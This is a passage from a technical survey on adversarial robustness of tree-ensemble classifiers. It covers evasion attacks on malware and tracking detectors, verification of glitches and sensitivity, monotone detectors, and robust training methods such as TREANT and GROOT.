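| Target | Version attacked | Attempts | Success | Was function tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDFrate, Xu and colleagues | Research copy | 500 files | 100% | Yes, in a sandbox |
| Windows malware forest, Dyrmishi and colleagues | Research model | 1,069 files | 23.75% | Yes, in a sandbox |
| Windows malware boosted trees, Anderson and colleagues | Research model | Up to 200 files per collection | 10% to 24% | Assumed; 8 of 10 checked files ran |
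| AdGraph, *A4* | Retrained copy | 1,430 requests | 59.93% | Assumed, with rules and help from ad servers |
| AdGraph, Siby and colleagues | Rebuilt copy | 691,602 altered addresses | 8.72% | Assumed |
| AdGraph with the website's help, Siby and colleagues | Rebuilt copy | Same test pages | 96.62% | Assumed |

In the two sandbox experiments, the edited files behaved as they had before and the forests classified them as harmless, which is enough to answer the LessWrong thread's objection for malware. The rates are weaker evidence about commercial detectors, because all the models in the table were built or rebuilt for research.

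### Does training on unrealistic edits protect against realistic ones?

Adversarial training needs many edited examples, and realistic ones are hard to produce, so Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether examples that are easier to produce would work. They retrained their malware forest on edited versions of 1,500 malicious files, using four editing methods in turn, and then attacked it again with AIMED. The first method, PGD, is a standard gradient attack, which they ran on a neural network instead of the forest. They also used MoEvA2, the genetic search by Simonetto and colleagues, with and without its validity rules.

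| Edits added to the training data | Edits that obey the rules | Time per edit | Accuracy under AIMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 76.25% |
| PGD | 0% | 0.002 s | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 without rules | 2% | Not given | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 with rules | 100% | 36 s | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 100% | 45.3 s | 95.24% |

Training on examples edited only in feature space gave no useful protection, even when the edits obeyed every rule the researchers had written, and quadrupling the number of examples to 6,000 made no difference. Training on real edited files that still worked raised accuracy on edited files by 19 percentage points and slightly improved it on unedited ones.

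The reason seems to be that the two kinds of edit move files to different places. Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the directions of the edits using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. The feature-space edits scored only 0.39 against those of AIMED. They were also much shorter. On average, their length was at most about 0.02 times the distance from the original file to the nearest harmless file that the forest classified correctly, compared with 42.26 times for AIMED.

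On average, AIMED moved a malicious file 42 times as far as the distance to the nearest harmless file, and the malware still worked. A few extreme files may account for much of that average. Even so, it shows that distance can be a very poor guide to the true label outside images. A perturbation budget small enough to exclude all harmless files would also exclude many edits that leave the malware working.

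The 95.24% needs some caution because the researchers trained and tested the forest with the same attack. Anderson and colleagues found that their editing software left marks in the files, such as unusual names for sections of the program. A detector retrained on those files might learn to recognise the marks and remain open to other attacks. AIMED uses the same kinds of change, so the forest may have learned a similar shortcut. Anderson and colleagues' retraining lowered the ransomware evasion rate from 12% (at most 24 files) to 8% (at most 16), a drop that could be partly chance.

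The other models that Dyrmishi and colleagues tested were neural networks, and the results differed. For botnet traffic, training on PGD edits raised accuracy under a realistic attack to 100% on all three datasets, from 0%, 70.84% and 84.85%, although none of the PGD edits met the constraints. The two attacks changed the traffic records in nearly the same direction, with similarities from 0.88 to 0.97, and changed the same feature most. For text classifiers, training on misspelled words, which take little compute to generate, gave partial protection against synonym substitutions. On one set of film reviews, it raised accuracy under a synonym attack from 12.22% to 19.57%, while training on realistic edits raised it to 27.51%.

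Whether unrealistic edits help therefore seems to depend on how closely they resemble realistic ones. A defender can learn this only by making some realistic edits too. The negative result for trees comes from one forest and one attack.

### Do real attackers do this?

Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues wrote *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023) with people from industry. They could not identify a real-world attacker who used gradients to craft an attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites this group for the absence of concrete evidence of such attacks in intrusion detection, and for the view that the most practical attacks are simple, blind changes that need no access to the model.

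Lacking gradients does little to protect tree ensembles, because attacks on trees rarely use them. Random edits evaded Anderson and colleagues' boosted trees almost as often as edits chosen through training. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could try random changes and keep whichever works best. It matters more whether anyone outside research edits files or pages to get past a tree-based detector.

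Public lists of incidents don't settle whether attacks still work when the edited object must keep its function. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, mostly from the MITRE ATLAS catalogue. In some of them, academics had attacked real systems without malice, so it was unclear who would want to do the same for gain.

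Web tracking provides better evidence. In CNAME cloaking, a website lets a tracker operate under one of the site's own subdomains, the kind of help that defeated the copy of AdGraph. Siby and colleagues cite measurements that found at least one such tracker on 1,762 of the 300,000 most popular sites in January 2020, and on 9.98% of the top 10,000 in a separate list that October. The tracking companies were presumably trying to get past ordinary blockers and filter lists, since AdGraph was a research system, but the disguise they deployed also works against AdGraph almost every time.

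Malware authors also evade commercial detectors, and some of their files turn up in current test data.

### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Joyce and colleagues collected more than 3.2 million files that first appeared on VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. They trained a LightGBM detector on the first 52 weeks and tested it on the last 12. It caught 94.48% of malicious files while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. They also set aside 6,315 malicious files as a "challenge" set. None of about 70 antivirus products detected these files at first, but five or more unrelated products flagged each one at least 30 days later.

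The detector did much worse on the challenge set. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 when every malicious file ranks above every harmless one, fell from 0.9971 on the ordinary test to 0.5722 on the challenge set. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) also notes the substantial drop.

Part of the drop in score comes from the mix of files. Half of the files in the ordinary test are malicious, compared with about 2% in the challenge test, and this score tends to fall when malicious files are rare. But Joyce and colleagues ran another test in which under 1% of files were malicious, and all of those came from families absent from the training data. The score there was 0.8992, so rarity alone can't explain the challenge test's 0.5722. The chance that the detector rates a random harmless file as more suspicious than a random malicious one doesn't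 depend on the mix, and it rose from 0.3% on the ordinary test to 4.6% on the challenge test.

The antivirus products that missed these files made genuine errors, if the later verdicts are right. But nobody made the files to fool this LightGBM model, and Joyce and colleagues labeled them by those verdicts without testing their behaviour. Some malware writers may have disguised their files deliberately, while others may just have written something new. The challenge set measures how well a tree ensemble handles malware that has already evaded other defences, so the model's score on it isn't a success rate for attacks on trees.

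## Can a fault be shown without knowing the true label?

The lender needed an experiment to find out whether extra savings changed an applicant's risk, but some faults can be shown with less knowledge. If a model breaks a rule that every correct model must obey, it is wrong somewhere, even if nobody can say where.

In the toy ensemble with b fixed at 3, raising a from 3 to 5 to 7 changes the sum from −1.3 to 0.7 to −0.8, so the predictions are minus, plus, minus. If the true class can switch at most once as a rises, at least one of these predictions is wrong. It may be the plus in the middle, but if the true labels are minus, plus, plus, it is the last minus. If we also know that a higher a can only favour plus, two inputs are enough to show an error, because the true labels can't be plus at 5 and minus at 7.

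The premise fails when both extremes have the same label. Very low and very high blood pressure are both dangerous, so a model that flags a patient at low pressure, clears them at normal pressure and flags them again at high pressure may be right each time. The premise can also fail when the rows describe different people. An applicant who earns 40,000 may default while another who earns 30,000 repays, even if the rest of their rows match, because the table doesn't record everything about them. The rule has to apply either to one applicant before and after a change, or to the best prediction anyone could make from the recorded features.

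### Glitches

Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, call this kind of oscillation over a short distance a glitch. In their example, a university's model rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. The change between 8.6 and 8.65 could be the cut-off, but the return to rejection at 8.7 looks wrong.

The definition uses three inputs, x⁻, x and x⁺, which differ only in feature i, with x in the middle. They form an α-glitch if the model's output f at x is either higher than at both neighbours or lower than at both, and

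min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / |x⁺ᵢ − x⁻ᵢ| ≥ α

The numerator is the smaller of the two jumps. In the toy ensemble, the jumps are 2 and 1.5 over a distance of 4, so the ratio is 0.375. Moving the outer points to just below 4 and exactly 6 raises the ratio to nearly 0.75.

A glitch needs two thresholds on the same feature, one on each side of x. Chandra and colleagues state that these thresholds must belong to different trees, but their proof doesn't establish this. A single tree that tests feature a against 4 and then 6 can output minus, plus, minus as a increases.

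Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given size is NP-complete, even when no tree has more than four levels. The proof again turns 3-SAT clauses into trees, and adds a control feature r. When r is low or high, the trees' outputs sum to the number of satisfied clauses. When r is in between, every tree outputs 0. The drop in the middle reaches its full size only if some assignment satisfies all the clauses.

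The researchers' search tool, Vikriti, extends Kantchelian's mixed-integer program. It makes three copies of the variables, one for each point, and forces the copies to agree on every feature except one. The search needs no starting input, so it covers the whole input space. It also requires the label to switch and then switch back, so it ignores smaller fluctuations in the score.

Vikriti found glitches in all 15 models in the main experiment, which had between 4 and 1,000 trees. Ten of these were ensembles from an earlier verification study. In an ordinary model for detecting spam web pages, 98 of the 99 features had a glitch. Glitches were much rarer near real data. The tool found 34 glitches near 2,200 test inputs from the ijcnn1 benchmark, while a search for any nearby prediction change found 258. It found none near the handwritten 2s and 6s.

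Chandra and colleagues argue that glitches usually indicate errors, but they don't show this in general. In one of their ijcnn1 examples, the labels of nearby training rows suggest that the true label may oscillate too. They also compared glitches with ordinary prediction changes and counted a change as "anticipated" if training rows with different labels lay close to the same test input. Some of those counts are hard to believe. For the 2s and 6s, they list 2,341 anticipated changes within a distance of 0.004, or about one grey level. A training 2 and a training 6 would both have to be almost identical to the same test image, but the closest digits in Goodfellow's comparison were 0.76 apart.

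Their best evidence comes from a breast-cancer model. One feature measures concave points in the outlines of cells, and a tumour with more of them is usually more likely to be malignant. As this feature rose from 0.0507 to 0.0526 to 0.0539, the model's estimated chance of malignancy went from 80% to 29% to 71%. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly. Their judgement supports the rule that the model broke, but no real patient could have these measurements, because the input gives the standard error of the cell radius as −0.6 and a standard error can't be negative.

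### Features that should not matter

Changing some features can't alter the true label. For example, a payment made with a stolen card is fraudulent whatever email address is given. If the model's label changes when the address does, the model was wrong either before or after the change.

*Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) searches for such contradictions. An ensemble is sensitive to a chosen set of features F if two inputs can agree on every feature outside F and still get different labels. Verification for a single input starts from a known row, but here the program has to find both inputs. The toy ensemble is sensitive to feature a because it labels (3, 3) minus and (5, 3) plus. If the true class depends only on b, one of those labels is wrong.

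A flip between two uncertain predictions matters less than one between two confident ones, so Ahmad and colleagues also define a gap p. The model must give one input a probability of at least 0.5 + p for the positive class, and the other at most 0.5 − p. Their experiments used p = 0.15, so one probability had to be at least 65% and the other at most 35%. The two toy inputs qualify because the standard conversion from a sum s to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), gives 21% and 67%.

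The problem is NP-complete even when F contains one feature. Ahmad and colleagues proved this for trees with three levels, and *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proved that it stays hard for trees with a single test. The newer proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a target k. Each number becomes a tree that adds it to the sum when a yes-or-no feature is on. One more tree, which tests the feature in F, adds either −k − 0.5 or −k + 0.5. Switching that feature changes the sign of the sum only if the chosen numbers add up to exactly k. Single-test trees are easy to verify around a given input under L-infinity distance, but here the solver can choose all the other features.

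Ahmad and colleagues' tool, SensPB, writes the problem as weighted sums of true-or-false variables. It rounds the leaf outputs in the direction that keeps every real contradiction, so if it finds none, none exists at the chosen gap. On a 20-tree diabetes model, SensPB took about 6 seconds per feature and Veritas took 198, but Veritas had the harder task of finding the largest possible difference in output. On a 100-tree Higgs model, SensPB averaged about 20 minutes per feature, and some features reached the one-hour limit.

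The two inputs may not resemble anything in the data. Varshney and colleagues show a pair of images that an ensemble classifies as a 3 and an 8, though both are meaningless blobs. Neither blob has a true digit, so neither classification misidentifies one. In a second pair, the first image closely resembles a 3 from the training data. Changing 20 pixels makes the model confidently classify it as an 8, though it still looks like a 3. This pair is much better evidence of a fault, but someone had to look at the images to establish that.

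SViM has two ways to keep its search near real data. One gives each input a plausibility score. For every feature, SViM takes the share of training rows whose value falls between the same two thresholds as the input's value, then multiplies the shares together. If 60% of rows have feature a below 4 and 50% have feature b below 5, the input (3, 3) scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. SViM looks for the contradictory pair with the highest product of scores. The score treats features as independent, so the search can favour a combination that never occurs, such as an age of 19 with 30 years in a job.

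The other approach finds boxes that contain no training rows and excludes them from the search. It can rule out the 19-year-old with the long career, but it may also rule out rare, real cases that are missing from the training set. SViM handles ensembles of up to 800 trees with eight levels each.

A single pair of inputs doesn't show how widespread the problem is. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) divides the input space into regions and estimates how much of it is sensitive, with an error bound that holds at a chosen confidence level. Real cases may be concentrated in a small part of that space, so the estimate may differ from the share of real cases at risk.

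### Detectors that added content can't fool

A monotone malware detector is built so that increasing certain features can never lower its suspicion score. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built one with XGBoost, which can impose this constraint during training. XGBoost limits the outputs allowed on each side of a split so that no tree's output falls as a constrained feature rises, which means the sum of the trees can't fall either. With this constraint on feature a, training could produce the toy's Tree 1 but not Tree 2, whose output drops from 0.5 to −1 when a reaches 6.

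The researchers checked which changes to an existing set of features an attacker could easily make without breaking the malware. An attacker can easily add an unused library function, but not remove one that the program needs. An attacker can also strip a digital signature but can't easily get one, so the researchers reversed that feature's coding to make it 1 when a trusted company has not signed the file. They dropped features that an attacker can change in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts. Eight of 13 feature categories remained, some only in part.

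Incer and colleagues trained the detector on files from before a given date and tested it on later files, repeating this for five dates between 2013 and 2014. It caught 61.9% of malware on average, with 1.0% false positives. An ordinary XGBoost model with all the features caught 74.6%, with 0.9% false positives. They treat the difference of about 13 percentage points as the detection given up for security. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the one-way rule from that of the dropped features.

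A combined detector, which flags a file if either model does, recovered most of the loss. It caught about 73% of malicious files with roughly 1% false positives. The monotone model caught 56%, and an attacker limited to the permitted changes can't get those files past the detector, but this guarantee doesn't cover the other 17%.

Microsoft also says that adding clean features doesn't evade monotone models, but removing malicious features could. For example, an attacker might replace a suspicious library function with their own code. Incer and colleagues considered such changes possible but difficult, and did not test how difficult. The rule also doesn't help against new malware that the model never flagged. A monotone detector trained in March 2013 caught 57% of malware at the time, but only 44% of malware from June 2014, with more false positives.

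### Properties that hold for every input

*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) extended this approach to five properties. (This is a different group from the one that represented leaves as a graph.) A robust accuracy score covers only the test inputs, and attackers may send very different ones, so the researchers wanted guarantees for every possible input.

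Any useful classifier must switch its label somewhere, so these properties limit changes in the score or protect only confident detections. Several depend on which features are "low-cost", meaning an attacker can change them with little time, money or effort. The table also includes insensitivity, the property that SensPB checks, in its strict form with no confidence gap.

| Property | Guarantee | Attacks ruled out | Attacks left open |
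|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Raising a chosen feature never lowers the suspicion score | Adding content that only raises such features | Removing suspicious content, or changing other features |
| Stability | Changing a chosen feature to any value moves the score by at most c | Faking that feature when the score is more than c above the cut-off | Faking it when the score is closer, or changing other features |
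| High confidence | Detections above a set confidence, such as 98%, survive any change to low-cost features | Cheap edits to confidently detected objects | Cheap edits to less certain detections, and all costly edits |
| Redundancy | Confident detections survive unless the attacker changes features in every low-cost group | Cheap edits that leave at least one group alone | Cheap edits across all groups, edits to less certain detections, and costly edits |
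| Small neighbourhood | If no feature moves by more than ε standard deviations, the score moves by at most c·ε | Many tiny edits when the score is more than c·ε above the cut-off | Larger edits, and tiny ones near the cut-off |
| Insensitivity | Changing the chosen features alone never changes the label | Every edit confined to those features | Edits to any other feature |

Breaking one of these properties doesn't always prove an error. If easy edits leave malware malicious, a detector that flags a file and then passes the edited version must be wrong about one of them. But a correct score can jump when an important feature changes, so a breach of stability or the small-neighbourhood property shows only that the model lacks a safety margin. Satisfying a property proves even less about accuracy, because a model that gives every file the same harmless score satisfies all six.

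Training must therefore also aim for accuracy. Chen and colleagues build a model from rules that each add a value to its score when their conditions hold. Such rules can represent any tree ensemble. Training alternates between adding rules and repairing the model. In a repair, a solver searches for a pair of inputs that violates a required property, training continues under a constraint that removes the violation, and the solver searches again. In one example, a detector of websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency rated a page with three background processes as less suspicious than the same page with one. The repair forced the page with three to score at least as high as the page with one. The method can fail to find a suitable model, but any model it returns satisfies the properties.

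For a detector of Twitter spam accounts, enforcing all five properties reduced the true positive rate by 5.4% and raised the false positive rate by 0.1%, compared with an ordinary XGBoost model. This loss in accuracy seems small, though it depends on the task and on how strict the chosen limits are.

*Beyond Robustness* (2021) objects that global properties don't account for which inputs actually occur. It cites Chen and colleagues' experiments, in which no model passed the stability check unless the researchers had trained it to. A guarantee over every input does cover the real ones, but a failure may involve only inputs that never occur in practice.

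A contradiction far from the training data matters more when an attacker chooses the inputs. No one chooses a patient's measurements to fool a breast-cancer model, so a contradiction far from any plausible patient has little practical importance. Malware authors, however, can submit any file that runs, including one unlike anything in the training data. A search for attacks that stays close to that data may miss the files they would send.

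## Why are tree ensembles fragile, and does robust training cure it?

Ordinary training does not favor thresholds that are far from the data. It scores a split by how well it separates the classes, and the score depends only on which side of the threshold each training row falls. A row that clears the threshold by 0.001 counts as much as one that clears it by 100.

### How a pure split becomes a weak one

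Suppose ten training rows have a single feature x. The rows labeled minus are at 4.1, 4.3, 4.5, 4.7 and 4.9, and the rows labeled plus are at 5.1, 8.1, 8.3, 8.5 and 8.7. The attacker can change x by up to 1.

| Threshold | Rows correct | Rows within 1 of the threshold | Rows correct under every edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 6.6 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Ordinary training sets the threshold at 5 because that separates the classes perfectly, but an attacker can then change the predictions for six of the ten rows with edits within the budget. A threshold of 6.6 misclassifies the plus at 5.1, but no allowed edit changes any prediction.

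The choice of feature can matter as much as the choice of threshold. In their work on robust decision trees, Chen and colleagues give an example with ten points. A split on one feature classifies eight of them correctly, but an attacker can flip all ten predictions. A split on the other feature classifies only seven correctly, but those seven stay correct under any edit of the same size.

Real ensembles show the same pattern. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, plotted the thresholds of boosted trees that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. More than 80% of the pixels have a value of either 0 or 1, and an ordinary ensemble often placed its thresholds very close to those values. A test such as "is this pixel below 0.01?" separates blank pixels from inked ones, but an attacker can flip the result by adding a grey too faint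 to see. An ensemble trained to resist changes of 0.3 placed almost all its thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, where changing a pixel from 0 or 1 by that amount can't cross them.

Trees also tend to rest a decision on a few features. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved a result about rule lists, which are trees with one long branch. They concluded that balanced datasets are unlikely to allow a robust rule list. If the list is "if A, predict minus; otherwise, if B, predict plus; otherwise predict minus", an attacker who makes A true turns every predicted plus into a minus with one edit, because the model never reaches the second rule. But one edit to a yes-or-no feature can be a large change in meaning. If A is "has defaulted on a loan before", changing it may well change the true label.

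Deeper trees seem to be more fragile. Gerlach and colleagues measured the L-infinity budget an attacker needed to flip about a tenth of the correct predictions of ordinary random forests. On the larger or more complex datasets, the attacker tended to need a smaller budget when the trees were deeper, while the number of trees had little effect. Depth probably matters because each extra level splits regions that are already small, so the new thresholds end up close to some of the rows.

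### Is fragility just test error in another form?

Gilmer and colleagues' sphere result shows that even a small error rate leaves most inputs close to an error. This sets only an upper limit on how far away the errors can be, so it is compatible with the polka-dot reply that the shape of the error region also matters.

In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. On a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions (the number of pixels in a digit image), a point is typically about 1/√784, or 0.036, from the equator. For a given error rate, errors are furthest from most other points when they form a round cap at one pole. A cap covering 0.2% of the surface starts about 2.88/√784, or 0.10, above the equator, so a typical point is about 0.10 from an error. With an error rate of 1.5%, the distance falls only to about 0.08. Errors scattered in small patches can be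 much closer.

The digit experiment by Kantchelian and colleagues is a good test of whether error rate alone determines robustness. The random forest and the polytope machine both had a test error of 0.20%, but exact measurements showed that the forest was easier to fool under all four distances. Equal test error therefore did not mean equal robustness, as the polka-dot reply would predict.

Each model made only four mistakes on 1,990 images, so their true error rates could differ, with each plausibly anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.5%. But on the sphere, reducing the error rate from 0.5% to 0.05% raises the upper limit on distance by only about a quarter. Digits don't lie on a sphere, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests that a hidden difference in accuracy is not the main explanation.

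A forest can be both accurate and fragile because of where its thresholds lie. Test images come from the same source as training images, so a pixel that is blank in the training images is usually blank in the test images too. Few test images land just past a threshold of 0.01, so the model's behavior there barely affects the test error, but an attacker can move an image into that range.

### Adding attacked examples to the training data

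Kantchelian and colleagues tried to harden their boosted ensemble with a method they call adversarial boosting. Before growing each new tree, they used their fast greedy search to edit every training image to fool the current ensemble, changing up to 28 pixels per image. They then trained the new tree on the original and edited images, giving each edited image its original label. Over 1,000 rounds, they generated more than 11 million edited images but never trained on more than 24,000 images at a time.

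The hardened ensemble needed trees six levels deep instead of four to reach an acceptable error rate. Its test error was 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for the original, a difference of one image. It appeared harder to fool than any other model in the experiment under L0 distance, but it was easier to fool than the original boosted ensemble under L1, L2 and L-infinity distance.

The solver could not finish its search on the hardened model, so the distances for that model are those of the smallest edits found in an hour. A smaller L0 edit may exist, so the L0 gain is unproven. The losses under the other three distances are more certain, because the edits found there were already smaller than the exact minima for the original model.

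Chen and colleagues suggested that the method failed under those distances because the earliest trees never train on the edits the program generates later, yet stay in the final ensemble with their weak thresholds. This could explain why the model didn't improve, but not why it became weaker. Another possible reason is that training against large changes to a few pixels rewards an ensemble for spreading its decision over many pixels. An attacker who can change every pixel slightly can then cross more thresholds.

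Adversarial training works better when the training edits are measured by the same distance as the test edits. Andriushchenko and Hein trained on edits from their Cube attack, which stays within an L-infinity budget. For telling 2s from 6s with a budget of 0.3, this raised robust accuracy from 10.4% to 84.9%, although ordinary accuracy fell from 99.6% to 97.7%.

### Scoring splits by their worst case

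Chen and colleagues changed how the program chooses each split. Let S(j, η, I) be the ordinary score for splitting the rows I on feature j at threshold η. The robust score is the lowest value that an attacker can force by moving each row by at most ε:

RS(j, η, I) = min S(j, η, I′), over all I′ with every row within ε of its original

The program chooses the feature and threshold with the highest robust score. Only rows within ε of the threshold can change sides, but the attacker can choose a side for each of them separately. With six such rows there are 64 combinations, and with a thousand there are far too many to check. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues therefore try only four combinations and take the lowest score:

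RS ≈ min{S₁, S₂, S₃, S₄}

The ten-row example shows how this works. Let the score be the drop in Gini impurity, which is the chance that two rows drawn at random from a group (with replacement) belong to different classes. The impurity before the split is 0.5. For the threshold at 5, the four cases are:

| Attacker's move | Rows below 5 | Rows at 5 or more | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁: none | 5 minus | 5 plus | 0.50 |
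| S₂: all nearby rows go right | none | 5 minus, 5 plus | 0 |
| S₃: all nearby rows go left | 5 minus, 1 plus | 4 plus | 0.33 |
| S₄: nearby rows swap sides | 1 plus | 5 minus, 4 plus | 0.06 |

The robust score at a threshold of 5 is therefore 0. At 6.6, no row is close enough to be moved across the threshold, so the score is always 0.33 and the program selects 6.6.

On the 2s and 6s, this method raised the average minimal L-infinity distance from 0.064 to 0.315, while accuracy fell from 99.8% to 99.7%. Chen and colleagues also report gains under L1 and L2 distance, which adversarial boosting had not achieved. Results were worse on other datasets. On cod-rna, a genetics dataset with eight features, the distance rose only from 0.034 to 0.054 and accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%.

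Accuracy sometimes improved. For a single tree trained on ionosphere radar data, it rose from 92.9% to 98.6%, although the test set had only 70 rows. Chen and colleagues suggest that thresholds with few rows nearby are also less sensitive to random noise, and that the cautious score discourages overfitting.

### Bounding the loss of the whole ensemble

A good score for each split doesn't guarantee a robust ensemble, because small changes in several trees can add up. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore train each new tree to reduce a bound on the loss of the whole ensemble under attack. Let y be +1 or −1 for the true class, F the sum of the trees f_t, and δ an edit within the budget:

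min y·F(x + δ) ≥ Σ_t min y·f_t(x + δ)

The right-hand side adds up the worst output each tree can reach separately. If this sum is positive, no edit within the budget can flip the prediction. Veritas and merging improve on this crude estimate.

For one-split trees, the program can calculate the exact worst case because the sum separates by feature. It sets the threshold at the midpoint of the range that gives the lowest loss. In the ten-row example, every threshold from just above 6.1 to 7.1 keeps the same nine rows safe, so the program chooses 6.6. For deeper trees, the program uses the bound, then prunes branches until the new tree is certain to lower that bound. Training time grows with the square of the number of rows, faster than in ordinary boosting.

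The estimate is loose for ordinary ensembles but tight for ensembles trained to minimise it. For the ordinary model that distinguishes 2s from 6s, the estimate gives an upper bound of 100% on robust error, while the exact robust error is 89.6%. For the robust model, the bound is 4.1% and the exact error is 3.8%.

The table gives accuracy on unedited inputs, then exact robust accuracy. Andriushchenko and Hein measured both for boosted trees with four levels. Budgets are L-infinity distances, with features scaled to between 0 and 1.

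| Data and budget | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Worst-case splits | Bounded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 99.3 → 19.0 | 100 → 73.0 | 99.3 → 86.9 | 99.3 → 93.4 |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 77.3 → 44.8 | 73.4 → 53.2 | 77.9 → 59.7 | 72.7 → 64.3 |
| cod-rna, 0.025 | 96.6 → 62.4 | 89.1 → 75.2 | 89.8 → 75.8 | 93.1 → 78.7 |
| Handwritten 1s and 5s, 0.3 | 99.9 → 9.3 | 98.7 → 91.0 | 99.7 → 97.1 | 99.8 → 98.7 |
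| Handwritten 2s and 6s, 0.3 | 99.6 → 10.4 | 97.7 → 84.9 | 99.5 → 93.1 | 99.3 → 96.2 |
| Sandals and sneakers, 0.1 | 98.3 → 0.2 | 94.5 → 85.9 | 96.9 → 86.8 | 96.4 → 92.0 |
| Speed-limit and roadworks signs, 0.03 | 99.1 → 94.0 | 99.0 → 91.6 | 98.5 → 90.3 | 97.4 → 95.3 |
| Speed limits 30 and 70, 0.03 | 85.8 → 68.6 | 83.8 → 73.3 | 88.5 → 71.2 | 86.2 → 79.1 |

Bounding the loss gave the highest robust accuracy on all eight datasets. The other two methods usually helped, but on the signs for speed limits and roadworks they left the ensemble less robust than ordinary training did. On all ten digits with a budget of 0.3, bounding the loss gave an ordinary accuracy of 97.3% and a robust accuracy of 87.5%. The best neural network in the comparison had an ordinary accuracy of 98.3% and a proven robust accuracy of 92.0%.

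### Attackers who respond to the finished tree

*TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) raised two objections to worst-case splits. Checking only four combinations can miss the attacker's best move, and a split that is safe when it is added can become unsafe later, because the attacker responds to the finished tree.

TREANT avoids checking combinations of the attacker's moves by choosing the leaf outputs and the attacker's best moves together. For each row the attacker can push across the threshold, it counts the larger of the two leaves' losses. The total is convex for common loss functions, so it has no false minima and a standard solver can find the best outputs.

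A small example shows the problem with later splits. Seven rows have target values −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and the loss is the sum of squared errors. An ordinary split puts the first three rows in a left leaf with output −1 and the rest in a right leaf with output 2, for a loss of 2. But an attacker can move the row with value 0 into the right leaf, which raises the loss to 5. TREANT accounts for that move by setting the outputs to −1.5 and 1.6, which reduces the loss under attack to 3.7.

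Now the program splits the right leaf again, into leaves with outputs 1 and 2. The row with value 0 would have an error of 1 in the new leaf with output 1, so the attacker leaves it on the left, where its error is 2.25. The extra split therefore slightly raises the loss under attack, to 3.75. TREANT prevents this with a constraint called attack invariance, which requires the attacker's earlier choice to remain among the best ones. Here it changes that leaf's output from 1 to 1.5, so the row's error is 2.25 on either side and the total loss under attack falls to 3.

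Calzavara and colleagues tested forests of such trees against attackers who change features according to set rules, with each change using up part of a budget. On census data, for example, an attacker could add up to four hours to a person's working week for 100 units. They measured the chance that a model ranks a random positive above a random negative, which would be 0.5 if the model were guessing. On credit-card data with the largest budget, TREANT scored 0.744 under attack, adversarial boosting 0.622 and worst-case splits 0.613.

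Worst-case splits usually did worse than adversarial boosting in this experiment, with some exceptions on the census data, but they beat adversarial training on six of the eight datasets in the table above. One study used an attack based on priced rules and the other used an L-infinity budget, so how robust a method looks can depend on whether its training assumptions match the test.

Some of the edits in the TREANT experiment may also change the true label. In a dataset of wines rated for quality, the attacker can raise the alcohol content of weaker wines and reduce their volatile acidity (the kind that makes wine taste vinegary). A wine changed this way might deserve a better rating, but the test counts a better rating as an error.

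### Faster, optimal and restricted trees

TREANT is slow because it runs a solver for each candidate split. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) replaces the solver with a quick calculation of worst-case Gini impurity. The resulting algorithm, GROOT, trains trees about a hundred times faster than TREANT, with competitive robust accuracy. The user can set a separate perturbation limit for each feature and adjust a parameter that trades accuracy on ordinary inputs against robustness.

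GROOT and TREANT build trees greedily, choosing one split at a time. In *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer (2021) searched for the best robust tree as a whole and found that the greedy methods already came close to it. Greedy training therefore does not seem to be the main obstacle to robustness for single trees small enough to optimise.

Yizheng Chen and colleagues adapted worst-case splitting to security problems in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2021). They set limits on how far an attacker is assumed to raise or lower each feature, based on how hard each change is to make. A spammer can easily post more messages but can't easily make an account older, so training can protect more heavily against changes in message count and rely on account age.

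*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara et al., 2023) instead makes verification fast by restricting the thresholds. If two trees test the same feature, their thresholds must be more than twice the budget apart. No value can then be within the budget of both thresholds, so an edit to one feature affects at most one tree. Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker's best total is therefore exactly the sum of the best results against each tree, which is only a crude estimate without the restriction. The restriction limits which ensembles the program can build, and it tightens as the budget grows.

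### Results since 2025

Gerlach and colleagues compared eight training methods on six datasets. They chose each L-infinity budget so that an attack would flip about a tenth of an ordinary forest's correct predictions. They then tuned every method for both ordinary and robust accuracy. The table gives median percentages for six of the eight methods, again with ordinary accuracy first.

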